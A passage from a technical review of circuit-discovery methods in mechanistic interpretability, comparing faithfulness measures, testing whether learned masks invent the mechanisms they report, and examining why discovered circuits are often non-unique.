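Conmy and colleagues also considered two other rules for using the logit difference:

- Match the model's score. This proved unstable, because the circuit's score can rise above the model's during the search. In one early run it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When the score is too high, the search discards helpful components that it would keep if the score were too low, so the result depends on the order in which it tests them.
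- Keep any edge whose removal changes the score a lot in either direction. This should protect negative heads, but it recovered the IOI circuit less well than simply maximising the logit difference.

They concluded that KL divergence was the "least flawed" measure they tried. Their comparison with the reference circuits supports this more strongly for ACDC than for learned masks. The scores below are areas under the curve, as in the comparison of zeros and counterfactuals. In every case, counterfactual activations replace those of the removed parts.

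| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task score | Learned mask, KL | Learned mask, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

KL divergence clearly helped learned masks only on IOI. The better argument for using it is that masks trained on a task score can produce circuits that behave unlike the model. No objective alone is enough to find every head. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and measure find different subsets of the heads in the known IOI circuit, and none finds them all.

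Negative heads also complicate the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Its circuit-model distance is meant to credit every part with a strong effect, whether helpful or harmful. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that it can instead penalize a method for finding negative parts that the model uses. A method that ranks parts by the size of their effect includes the negative ones, which lowers the circuit's logit difference and so increases its distance from the model.

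### Always answering 99

On the usual Greater-Than score, a circuit that always answers 99 without using the start year would get 100% on nearly every prompt, well above the full model's 81.7%. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a sharper score, which subtracts the total probability of the ten endings before the start year from that of the ten after it. For 1732, those endings are 22 to 31 and 33 to 42. A circuit that always answers 99 gets zero on this score unless the start year ends in 89 or later.

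The new score still measures performance rather than resemblance to the model, since a circuit that always answered with the very next year would get 100%. Bhaskar and colleagues also check whether the circuit ranks the hundred possible endings in the same order as the model, which does test resemblance. But when they compare methods by task score, they treat higher as better, and so do Bian and colleagues. Both papers also report KL divergence.

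### Masks that correct the model

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained masks to correct a model's mistakes. They collected school mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nearly always got wrong, and had another language model correct the answers. They then trained a mask on the frozen weights to make the corrected answers more likely, with a second loss to preserve answers that were already right. Each gate in the mask controls one row of an MLP weight matrix. Finally, they refined the mask by rewarding the masked model's own good answers, and reopened gates that did not need to stay shut.

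Closing 1.49% of the rows raised Qwen's accuracy on these problems from 0% to 50.5%, and closing 1.40% raised Llama's from 6% to 69%. These figures cover all the problems, including those used for training. But masks trained on one type of error also raised accuracy by an average of 15 points in Qwen and 46 in Llama when Liu and colleagues reworded the problems, so the masks had not just adapted to particular wordings.

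This is useful to someone who wants to fix the model, but the masked network is a poor description of the original. Llama gets 94% of the problems wrong, and its masked version gets 31%. A mask trained on KL divergence would tend to keep the rows that Liu and colleagues closed, because closing them changes the output. If those rows do cause the mistakes, an explanation of the mistakes has to include them, but training the mask on label loss removes them.

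*EXCISE* (2026) describes masks that combine the two targets by applying each to different inputs. Some of the inputs are medical questions with an added sentence that points to a wrong answer, and on these, training lowers the model's preference for that answer. A KL term keeps its output from changing much on the same questions without the sentence. Even so, only one of the five models had a candidate mask that kept accuracy on the questions without the added sentence within 2 points of the original.

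### When KL divergence and accuracy disagree

In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that answer multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-1.7B. They covered ten subjects, including astronomy and international law, with 12 questions per subject for finding circuits and 24 new ones for testing them. Their faithfulness score is

1 − KL(circuit) / KL(everything replaced),

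so 1 is a perfect match with the model and 0 is no better than replacing every component with its activation on another question.

On the new questions, the methods' average faithfulness ranged from about 0 to 0.42. Tsui and colleagues' search, which uses KL divergence to accept or reject each candidate, preserved much more of the model's behaviour than methods that keep the top-ranked components. Accuracy differed little between methods, ranging from 13% to 21%, compared with 64% for the full model and 25% for guessing. Their search beat attribution patching by 2 points, which could easily be chance.

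KL divergence was the more sensitive measure here, but the comparison slightly favored it. Every circuit was too damaged to answer new questions, so there was little accuracy to compare. On the questions used to find the circuits, accuracy did separate the methods. The best method kept 74% of the model's accuracy, and the others kept only about 20%. A search that selects circuits by KL divergence also has an advantage when the circuits are evaluated by KL divergence.

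*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both measures because accuracy alone cannot show whether a circuit reproduces the model's output. It also reports how often the circuit and the original model choose the same answer, which is easier to interpret than a divergence.

Accuracy can mislead engineers too. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that pruned language models can pass multiple-choice tests but fail when they have to produce the answer themselves. In one comparison, pruning cut the share of questions the model answered correctly from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share for which at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The pruned model could still generate the right answers, but it was less likely to rank them first.

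### When accuracy is the right test

Accuracy is the right test if the question is which parts of a network are enough for an ability, and it doesn't matter if the circuit does better than the model. Labels are also the only possible target when the full model gives no output worth matching, as with Kumon and Yanaka's subject sentences and Cao and colleagues' parts of speech. Mueller and colleagues accept both finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it. They note that many studies mix these aims, for example by searching for every influential part and then scoring the circuit on performance.

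KL divergence also penalises changes unrelated to the behaviour. If a mask shifts probability from "them" to "her" on an IOI prompt, the divergence rises even though the preference between the two names is unchanged. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the candidate answers, as Bhaskar and colleagues do for the hundred endings in Greater-Than. But then nothing constrains the rest of the output, which can drift far from the full model's, as it does in DiscoGP's IOI circuit.

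KL divergence also has numerical problems. It becomes infinite when a computer rounds a tiny probability to zero, so *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports task scores in its main text, although its KL experiments led to much the same conclusions. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that rounding errors distort the scores of single edges below about one millionth. This can change which minor edges pass a very low threshold, but it hardly affects the ranking of the largest ones. ACDC's threshold of 0.004 is thousands of times higher than one millionth, so rounding is unlikely to explain the missing negative heads.

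### What equal outputs leave open

An average divergence can hide large errors. Edge Pruning's 0.20 on IOI could come from a slight mismatch on every prompt, or from a perfect match on eight prompts out of nine and, on the ninth, a swap from 90–10 in favour of one name to 90–10 in favour of the other. DiffMask at least fixes the permitted change in output in advance, whereas in Edge Pruning the change depends on the target size.

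Even a divergence of zero would show only that the circuit and the model give the same outputs on the prompts tested. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that such a circuit can still misrepresent how the model computes those outputs. Suppose one head raises the score of the right name by 2 on every prompt and a negative head lowers it by 2. A mask can remove both without changing the output, and doing so lowers the L0 penalty. The circuit would then be perfectly faithful but leave out two heads that affect every prediction. CoFi's comparison of internal layers, which circuit discovery dropped, could catch some cases like this if it compared activations at a point between the two heads.

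A model with a known circuit would let researchers compare the targets directly. Mueller and colleagues have trained one that performs IOI with a circuit chosen in advance, so they can count the correct edges that a method finds. Researchers could build a similar model with a negative head and a known type of mistake. They could then train the same kind of mask on label loss, logit difference and KL divergence, with the same replacement values and circuit size. Finally, they could check which masks keep the negative head and the parts that cause the mistake.

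For ordinary models, whose circuits nobody knows, a good test would use a task that the model gets wrong about a third of the time. A circuit that explains the model should make the same mistakes on new prompts. IOI is poorly suited to this test because GPT-2 Small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on fewer than 1% of prompts.

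## Whether a mask search can create the ability it reports

Circuit discovery freezes the surviving weights because retraining them, though useful for compressing a model, would undermine an explanation of the original. But training a mask is still a form of learning, since selecting which parts to keep can produce a network that does something the original did not, even if the weights stay the same.

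### Learning a task by masking alone

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, used masks to teach an image network new tasks. This is the method that Cao and colleagues cite as a model for subnetwork probing. The network, VGG-16, had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Mallya and colleagues froze its weights and gave each one a trainable score. A weight stays if its score is at least 0.005 and otherwise becomes zero. Each task has its own mask and its own new output layer. The table compares the error rates with those of two alternatives:

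| Task | Training images | New output layer only | Mask and output layer | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 5,994 | 36.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Car models | 8,144 | 54.7% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 16,000 | 58.5% | 22.7% | 23.5% |

The masks removed only 14% to 27% of the weights, but did slightly better than fine-tuning. Much of what they needed was already in the network, which had learned useful visual features from ImageNet. But masks also worked on a ResNet-50, another image network, with random weights, where they identified 34% of the birds (from 200 species) and 56% of the sketches (from 250 categories). The trained output layer may account for some of this accuracy, since Mallya and colleagues don't report how well it does on an unmasked random network.

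Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed that doubt by training no weights at all, not even in the output layer. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each random weight w a score s and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. The update is

s ← s − α (∂L/∂I) Z w,

where L is the loss, α the learning rate, Z the signal entering the connection and I the total input to the neuron at its other end. This is the update from movement pruning with the weights held still. In a random Wide ResNet-50, it found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet and was smaller.

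The effect also occurs in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied several masks to one layer of random weights, so that each mask produced a different layer. The resulting model scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU on two standard translation datasets. With pretrained word embeddings, it scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of trained transformers' scores.

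### How large the random network has to be

Masks can do this because a large network contains so many subnetworks. Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal argument. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork happens to be close enough to a good trained network, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them is good enough is about

(1 − q)^S.

Thirty on/off switches give about a billion subnetworks. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance (q) of working, the chance that none works is 34%. With 35 switches, that chance falls to about one in a quadrillion. The calculation treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues offer it only as intuition for infinitely wide networks.

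Mathematicians later proved a finite version, the strong lottery ticket theorem, for fully connected networks. With high probability, a random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any target network of a given size. The random network needs to be about twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's size and the required accuracy.

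The logarithm comes from building each target weight as a sum of random ones. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, so at least one subset's sum will almost certainly be very close to the target. Each extra number doubles the count of subsets, so a match ten times closer takes only three or four more numbers.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* mainly studies models trained on strings of nested brackets (Dyck grammars), but it also extends the theorem to transformers. With high probability, a large enough random transformer can be made to approximate any given smaller one by masking individual weights. The same random transformer therefore contains approximations of many transformers that work quite differently from one another. The proof does not cover masks over whole heads, or show that a search on a trained model will find a solution the model does not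 itself use.

### How many choices a circuit mask has

A rough way to compare masks is to count the bits needed to specify one. The examples below are for GPT-2 Small, with sizes like those of IOI circuits in earlier sections:

| Mask over | Switches | Example | Bits to specify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 26 heads | About 95 |
| Edges | 32,923 | 1,100 edges | About 7,000 |
| Weights in heads and MLPs | About 85 million | 1.8% of the weights | About 11 million |

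The answer to an IOI prompt is one of two names, so its label provides at most one bit. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts for IOI, so the labels provided fewer bits than even the head mask contains. Edge Pruning used between 200 and 100,000 prompts, whose labels could provide far fewer bits than its edge masks contain at the low end and far more at the high end. A weight mask contains more bits than the labels in any of these datasets could provide. Matching the model's whole output distribution constrains a mask more than matching labels does, but prompts from a single template add little new information after the first few.

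These counts are only upper limits on what a mask can learn, because they ignore what the masked parts can do. The theorem relies on a large supply of small pieces that can be combined to approximate any weight. A head in GPT-2 Small is a fixed block of about 200,000 weights with a single switch, so a head mask has no such pieces to combine. Edge masks have more freedom because they can change each head's input, but they can't change what the head computes from a given input.

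Most circuit studies also start from a task the full model can already do. GPT-2 Small gets IOI right 99% of the time, so a mask doesn't have to create that ability. The greater risk is that the mask reaches the same answers through a different mechanism from the one the full model uses. A mask could plausibly create an ability when the full model fails at the task, as in Kumon and Yanaka's translation experiment.

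### Searching a network with nothing to find

Conmy and colleagues tested whether their methods would find circuits that don't exist. They used the induction task and a small transformer with two layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They made a reset model by shuffling the entries of the transformer's query, key and value matrices. This destroys the learned algorithm but barely changes properties such as the average size of the activations. They then searched the reset model for a circuit that reproduced the trained model's output.

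All the methods came much closer to that output when they searched the trained model, so their results reflected something real in it. But when removed parts were set to zero, the gradient ranking and the learned masks could also fit the reset model. When removed parts were given counterfactual activations instead, the learned masks could still fit it "to some extent".

A mask can improve the fit to the trained model without creating induction. Suppose the trained model gives the right token a probability of 90% and the reset model gives it 1%, with both giving the rest to the same wrong token. If the mask removes the heads responsible for the wrong answer and the reset model's probabilities become 50–50, the KL divergence falls from 3.8 to 0.37, although the network still doesn't favor the right token. The test therefore shows that these methods can improve their score when there is no mechanism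 to find, but it doesn't show that they can build one. The subnetwork probe's high tagging score on a BERT with reset layers is similarly ambiguous, because a trained output layer helped.

Haider and colleagues argue that counterfactual activations prevent pruning from learning a new solution because they push towards a different answer. They say that pruning with zeros or averages might learn one, as in a random network. This is plausible, but they don't test it on a reset model, and Conmy and colleagues' result only partly supports it.

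In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found it much easier to get good scores with counterfactuals than with averages, but the circuits were less satisfactory. One of their tasks depends on whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the counterfactual activations already supply the name, and the circuit can leave out the parts that copy it.

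Testing on new examples, another common safeguard, rules out a mask that has memorised its training prompts but not one that has learned a new rule. The masks of Mallya and colleagues and of Ramanujan and colleagues also worked on new images, including when the weights were random.

The evidence makes it a serious possibility that a mask search over single weights creates the mechanism it reports, particularly when removed weights are set to zero and the mask is trained on labels. This is much less likely for a mask over 144 heads that must match the original model's output when the removed heads' activations are replaced with activations from counterfactual inputs. The risk for edge masks is somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

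### Training a model to have small circuits

Some researchers instead train the weights so that the circuits become small enough to understand. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code so that most of the weights ended up at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually lowered the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

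They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. The nodes are very small: single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a trainable number between −1 and 1, and its gate is open if the number is positive. This step has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. The objective is

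loss = task loss + c × (number of open gates),

where c is a fixed price per node. A removed node takes its average value over the training data. After training the mask, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the task loss reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

This procedure allows a lot of fitting. The task loss rewards right answers rather than matching the model's own output. The settings for each model and task come from 256 pruning runs. A final step rescales the circuit's output scores, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is justified in general. They also tried hard concrete gates, but these did not beat their own method.

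At the same task loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the quote type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

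The best evidence that the masks found real mechanisms is that one circuit correctly predicted a new error in the full, unpruned model, which an invented circuit would be unlikely to do. The task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

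Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so training them is not a practical way to build large systems. To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They trained hybrids, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, to match the dense model's predictions.

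They then changed a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and passed the change through the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark when it had opened with a double one. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These results show that some channels in the sparse model correspond to information the dense model uses, but not that the dense model processes it through the same circuit.

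### Condensing a circuit in an existing model

*Circuit Condensation* describes a way to retrain an existing model so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges. The original weights stay frozen, but training adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies them. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges using attribution patching with integrated gradients.
2. Replace the lowest-ranked 30% with counterfactual activations.
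3. Train the adapter so that the masked model's predictions match the original model's.
4. Accept the cut if task accuracy stays within 5 points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

The paper tests four behaviours, including IOI, in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the strongest standard method in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without an adapter, the same search found circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so nearly all of the reduction came from changing the weights.

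The choice of edges still matters. With every edge closed, accuracy was no better than chance. In all 32 combinations, random masks with as many edges as the condensed circuits failed to match them, with up to 2,000 steps of adapter training. The listed controls don't include a reset model, so they don't show how much adapter training could build from scratch if it could also select the edges.

The condensed circuits reproduce the original models' behaviour well, giving the same answer on a median of 96.5% of new examples. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit found without retraining. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adapter was trained to match the original model's predictions. The paper avoids a label loss to keep the adapter from relearning the answers through the surviving edges,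 but an adapter can relearn the original model's output distribution in the same way.

There is also some continuity in the edges, since in the median case standard discovery on the original model ranked all of a condensed circuit's edges within the top 13%. In GPT-2 Small, the condensed IOI circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which belong to the hand-made circuit. The circuit found without retraining has 61 heads, 25 of which belong to the hand-made circuit. Condensation therefore removed many heads outside the hand-made circuit, but also some within it.

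It is less certain whether those edges still serve the same function. The paper tests this by taking two IOI prompts and swapping the signal that steers attention away from the repeated name. If the model follows the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described, its answer should change in a predictable way. The answer changed as predicted for 93.0% of pairs in the condensed circuit, but for only 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published algorithm more closely than GPT-2 does. This makes it easier to understand but less accurate as a description of GPT-2, which probably has other ways of reaching the answer.

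A variant that trained the gates and the adapter together, without the gradual cuts, found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, however, it found one with 5 edges, compared with 58 for the condensed circuit. Five edges can connect only a few of the 26 heads in the hand-made circuit, so the adapter had probably taken over much of the other heads' work. This is the same problem as the drifting heads in pruned translation models.

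A circuit found after retraining is therefore good evidence about the retrained model, and it suggests which parts of the original to examine first. It can't show how many parts the original needs, because retraining changed that number.

### Controls a study should run

The experiments above suggest five checks for anyone who reports a circuit found with a learned mask:

- Run the same search on several reset copies of the model, with the same replacement values, number of prompts and amount of tuning. Report the divergence at each circuit size for both the trained and reset models, along with the divergence from simply guessing between the candidate answers.
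- Train a mask to produce an answer that the model doesn't normally give, such as the repeated name in IOI. This adapts the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. If a mask of the same size succeeds, it has enough freedom to create behaviour, and success on the real task means less.
- Test the circuit on new sentence templates as well as new names, and state how many gates and prompts the search used.
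- Use the circuit to predict an error or a change in behaviour on new inputs, then check the prediction in the full, unmasked model.
- If the weights were trained, apply the final mask to the original weights as well. The difference in faithfulness shows how much the circuit depends on the retraining.

The reset-model check takes about as long per copy as the original search. For Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small, that is less than an hour on one GPU.

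## Whether the smallest sufficient subnetwork is the mechanism

A circuit can pass every check for invented behaviour and still be one of many that would pass. In compression, any small network that works is good enough. Circuit discovery kept this assumption, which becomes a problem when researchers present the circuit they found as the way the model performs the task.

### Two heads, one signal

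Suppose that heads A and B each add 1 to the same place in the residual stream when a name occurs twice. A later component responds to their sum, but only up to 1. In the full model, the sum is 2 and the right name gets a probability of 90%. Removing either head alone reduces the sum to 1 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Removing both makes the prediction 50–50, a KL divergence of 0.37 from the full model. The table adds an L0 penalty of 0.05 per head.

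| Circuit | Loss | Works alone? | Does removing it break the model? | Contains every head that writes the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 0.05 | Yes | No | No |
| A and B | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | 0.37 | No | No | No |

Training therefore deletes one head, and which one depends on the random draws of the gates. If A's gate is shut in more of the early draws, the task loss pushes B's gate open to compensate. Keeping A then adds 0.05 to the training loss and contributes nothing, so its gate closes, though another seed would have kept A.

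The example separates four properties that a single faithfulness score runs together:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated.
- **Necessity:** the model loses the behaviour when the circuit is ablated.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every part that contributes. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model and comparing the damage. Removing A ruins the circuit that consists of A, but the model still has B.
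- **Uniqueness:** no other circuit of similar size does as well.

A faithfulness loss rewards sufficiency, and the L0 penalty rewards small size. Neither term rewards necessity or uniqueness, and where parts are redundant, the penalty works against completeness. Despite its name, DiscoGP's completeness term rewards necessity, because it favors circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail. In the toy case, giving that term a weight above about 0.1 would make the total loss lower with both heads than with one.

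### What changes with the seed

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of the IOI, Greater-Than and pronoun tasks. Sparsity and KL divergence hardly varied across seeds, but the edges did. The intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. Circuits of equal size with an IoU in this range share 67% to 82% of their edges. Two random circuits as sparse as the ones for IOI would have an IoU of about 0.01, so the search is far from arbitrary. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant.

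More of a circuit's edges could be redundant than differ between runs. If two edges are interchangeable and each run keeps one at random, two runs will keep the same edge half the time. So if half of a circuit's edges came from such pairs, two runs would still share 75% of their edges, an IoU of 0.6.

Their comparison of single edges, each removed once from the circuit and once from the model, also fits this picture. It tests completeness one edge at a time, and the edges that mattered only to the circuit are like head A after the mask has deleted B. Removing them had much smaller effects than removing the important edges, which suggests partial backups more than perfect duplicates.

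The training target also affects how much the circuits vary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports reruns of Edge Pruning on IOI in which the lowest IoU between any two circuits was 0.34 with a KL target and 0.064 with a task loss on the right answer. On Docstring the figures were 0.34 and 0.11. The paper treats the agreement under KL as only apparent, because matching the whole vocabulary forces the mask to keep edges that matter little to the task. But the model does produce that whole distribution, and ruling out more wrong circuits is an advantage when the goal is to explain the model. Circuit size may also account for part of the difference, since the IOI circuits averaged 499 edges with KL and 320 with the task loss.

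Methods without learned masks are also unstable. ACDC visits the heads of a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary. When the same paper shuffled that order on IOI, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any of them. With zeros in place of counterfactual activations, they shared 302 of 6,951.

### Circuits trained to be different

Small networks can be searched exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs on logical functions and enumerated every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises what they found: several circuits with no errors in one network, several readings of a single circuit, and several algorithms that all passed the causal tests. The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size. The search used no optimiser, so bad luck in training cannot explain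 why there were so many. Méloux and colleagues also found that year that gradient-based attribution scores vary greatly from input to input, which adds a statistical source of disagreement.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for more than one circuit for the same task in GPT-2 Small. It learns edge masks with DiscoGP and sets removed edges to zero. After finding one circuit, it trains another with an added penalty on every edge the first one used. On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both 100% accurate. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random circuits of these sizes, and their intersection over union (IoU) was 4.1%. Across eight other tasks or groups of tasks, the IoU was between 5% and 11%.

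The 4.1% shows how different two circuits can be made, but it is weak evidence of how different they usually are. With new seeds and no added penalty, the IoU on IOI was 18.5%, about 12 times the level expected by chance.

The paper concludes that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, but the low overlap between its circuits is weak evidence for this. Twenty circuits trained to avoid one another averaged 929 edges and had 11 in common, and those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. The circuits therefore differed only in edges that together added less than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

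The two IOI circuits also do not behave like independent routes. If they were independent, removing the first should leave the second working. With the first circuit removed, the network still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges but got only 46% of the answers right, slightly below chance. The shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or the other edges may interfere.

### A circuit with three edges

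An exhaustive search of the 11 shared edges found three that are together enough for 86.7% accuracy on IOI. They run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

This three-edge circuit shows that a subnetwork can be sufficient for a task yet work very differently from the full model. In the hand-made circuit, that head is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the inputs that determine where it attends, so it probably attends evenly to the whole prompt. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, it lowers the repeated name's score most, leaving the other name with the higher score. This gives the right answer because every IOI prompt repeats exactly one of two names. The head would then help in the circuit although it lowers performance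 in the full model. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it follows from the circuit's connections and the head's known behavior.

The three edges also matter for the argument about uniqueness, because circuits with few edges in common depended on them. Deleting them from these low-overlap circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%. When the search excluded them, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. It did find sparse circuits without them when each mask had to handle only one order of the names, such as prompts where the first name is the one repeated. These edges are therefore hard to avoid when a single mask must cover both orders, and this reflects the dataset as well as the model.

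In the full model, deleting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. This looks like redundancy. It is odd, though, that deleting both the head's edge to the output and its value input made the model score the wrong name higher, because without the output edge, the value input can affect the answer only indirectly.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* backs its experiments with a counting argument. It treats every edge as adding a fixed vector to the model's output scores. There are far more sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, so at least two sets must give nearly the same output, and with enough sets, two that do so will also have little overlap. The small differences in their scores do not change the leading answer if it is far enough ahead.

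The argument has two gaps. It shows that two circuits agree with each other but assumes that they agree with the full model, and its counting works only for small datasets. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 Small, which allows about 10^47 sets of edges. If each output score can take ten distinguishable values, 47 scores have about as many possible combinations as there are sets, and 24 IOI prompts with two candidate names each already supply 48 scores. With that many scores, the theorem no longer guarantees that two sets give the same ones, though this may well happen because real edges have similar effects on similar prompts.

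### Different edges, the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tests whether circuits with different edges also do different things. It uses ACDC to find circuits for continuing a sequence of unrelated words that has already appeared once. There are five conditions, with words drawn from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

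The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, the average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.37 for circuits from different bands and 0.39 for repeated searches within a band, so most of the variation came from the search and very little from the words. In the four larger models, circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on their own band and 86% to 95% on the others. The edges common to all five conditions lacked some accuracy, but using every edge found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of what was missing.

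The paper's headline figure, that edges specific to one band help other bands 81% to 97% as much as they help their own, is less certain. In every model, the gain on a band's own words equals the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added all of a band's remaining edges, including many that other bands share, so high transfer would be expected.

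A control experiment shows that the comparison can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Small transformers learned two rules, copying the answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, and the first token determined which rule applied. In six of them, ablating the attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating the MLPs damaged only recall. ACDC circuits for the two rules had an IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

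These results suggest that, at least for copying, many different edge lists can describe the same computation. The paper doesn't test whether learned masks behave the same way and leaves that to future work.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat a circuit as one mechanism when it contains several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this using attribution patching with integrated gradients, again without learned masks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on recalling which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned a single circuit of the same size, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

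Of that circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 70% were in just one, and 2% were in neither. The circuit was mostly the two single-task circuits merged, but measuring its faithfulness did not reveal this.

The same may happen within a task. The paper made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the word order or the number of people, and tested each circuit on the other variants of its task. In 43 of 136 pairs, the circuits transferred both ways, in 86 only one way, and in 7 neither way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list fell from 0.93 on those questions to 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A one-way transfer may only mean that the harder variant needs extra parts, so the 7 pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence of separate mechanisms.

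Edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer here too. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all, so it barely distinguished the first two groups.

A circuit can also be stable because it is general. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods to find circuits for single prompts, then kept the parts that recurred in at least half the prompts for a task. Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that these recurring parts cover. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's circuit.

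| Unit | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole components recur reliably, but largely because every task uses them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The neurons in a circuit are specific to a task but vary from prompt to prompt. The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23.

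Li and Subramani point out that reuse may be a strength of the model rather than a fault of the method, since general parts could help the model handle new tasks. A circuit made of such parts can be necessary for a task even if researchers learn little from it about how the model does that task in particular.

### How much non-uniqueness matters

Researchers draw three conclusions from all this. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* draws the most sceptical one, that a discovered circuit cannot be called *the* mechanism, though it still regards each circuit as meaningful. The claim is right about any single run with a sparsity penalty, because the toy case alone shows that such a run can't establish that its circuit is the only one.

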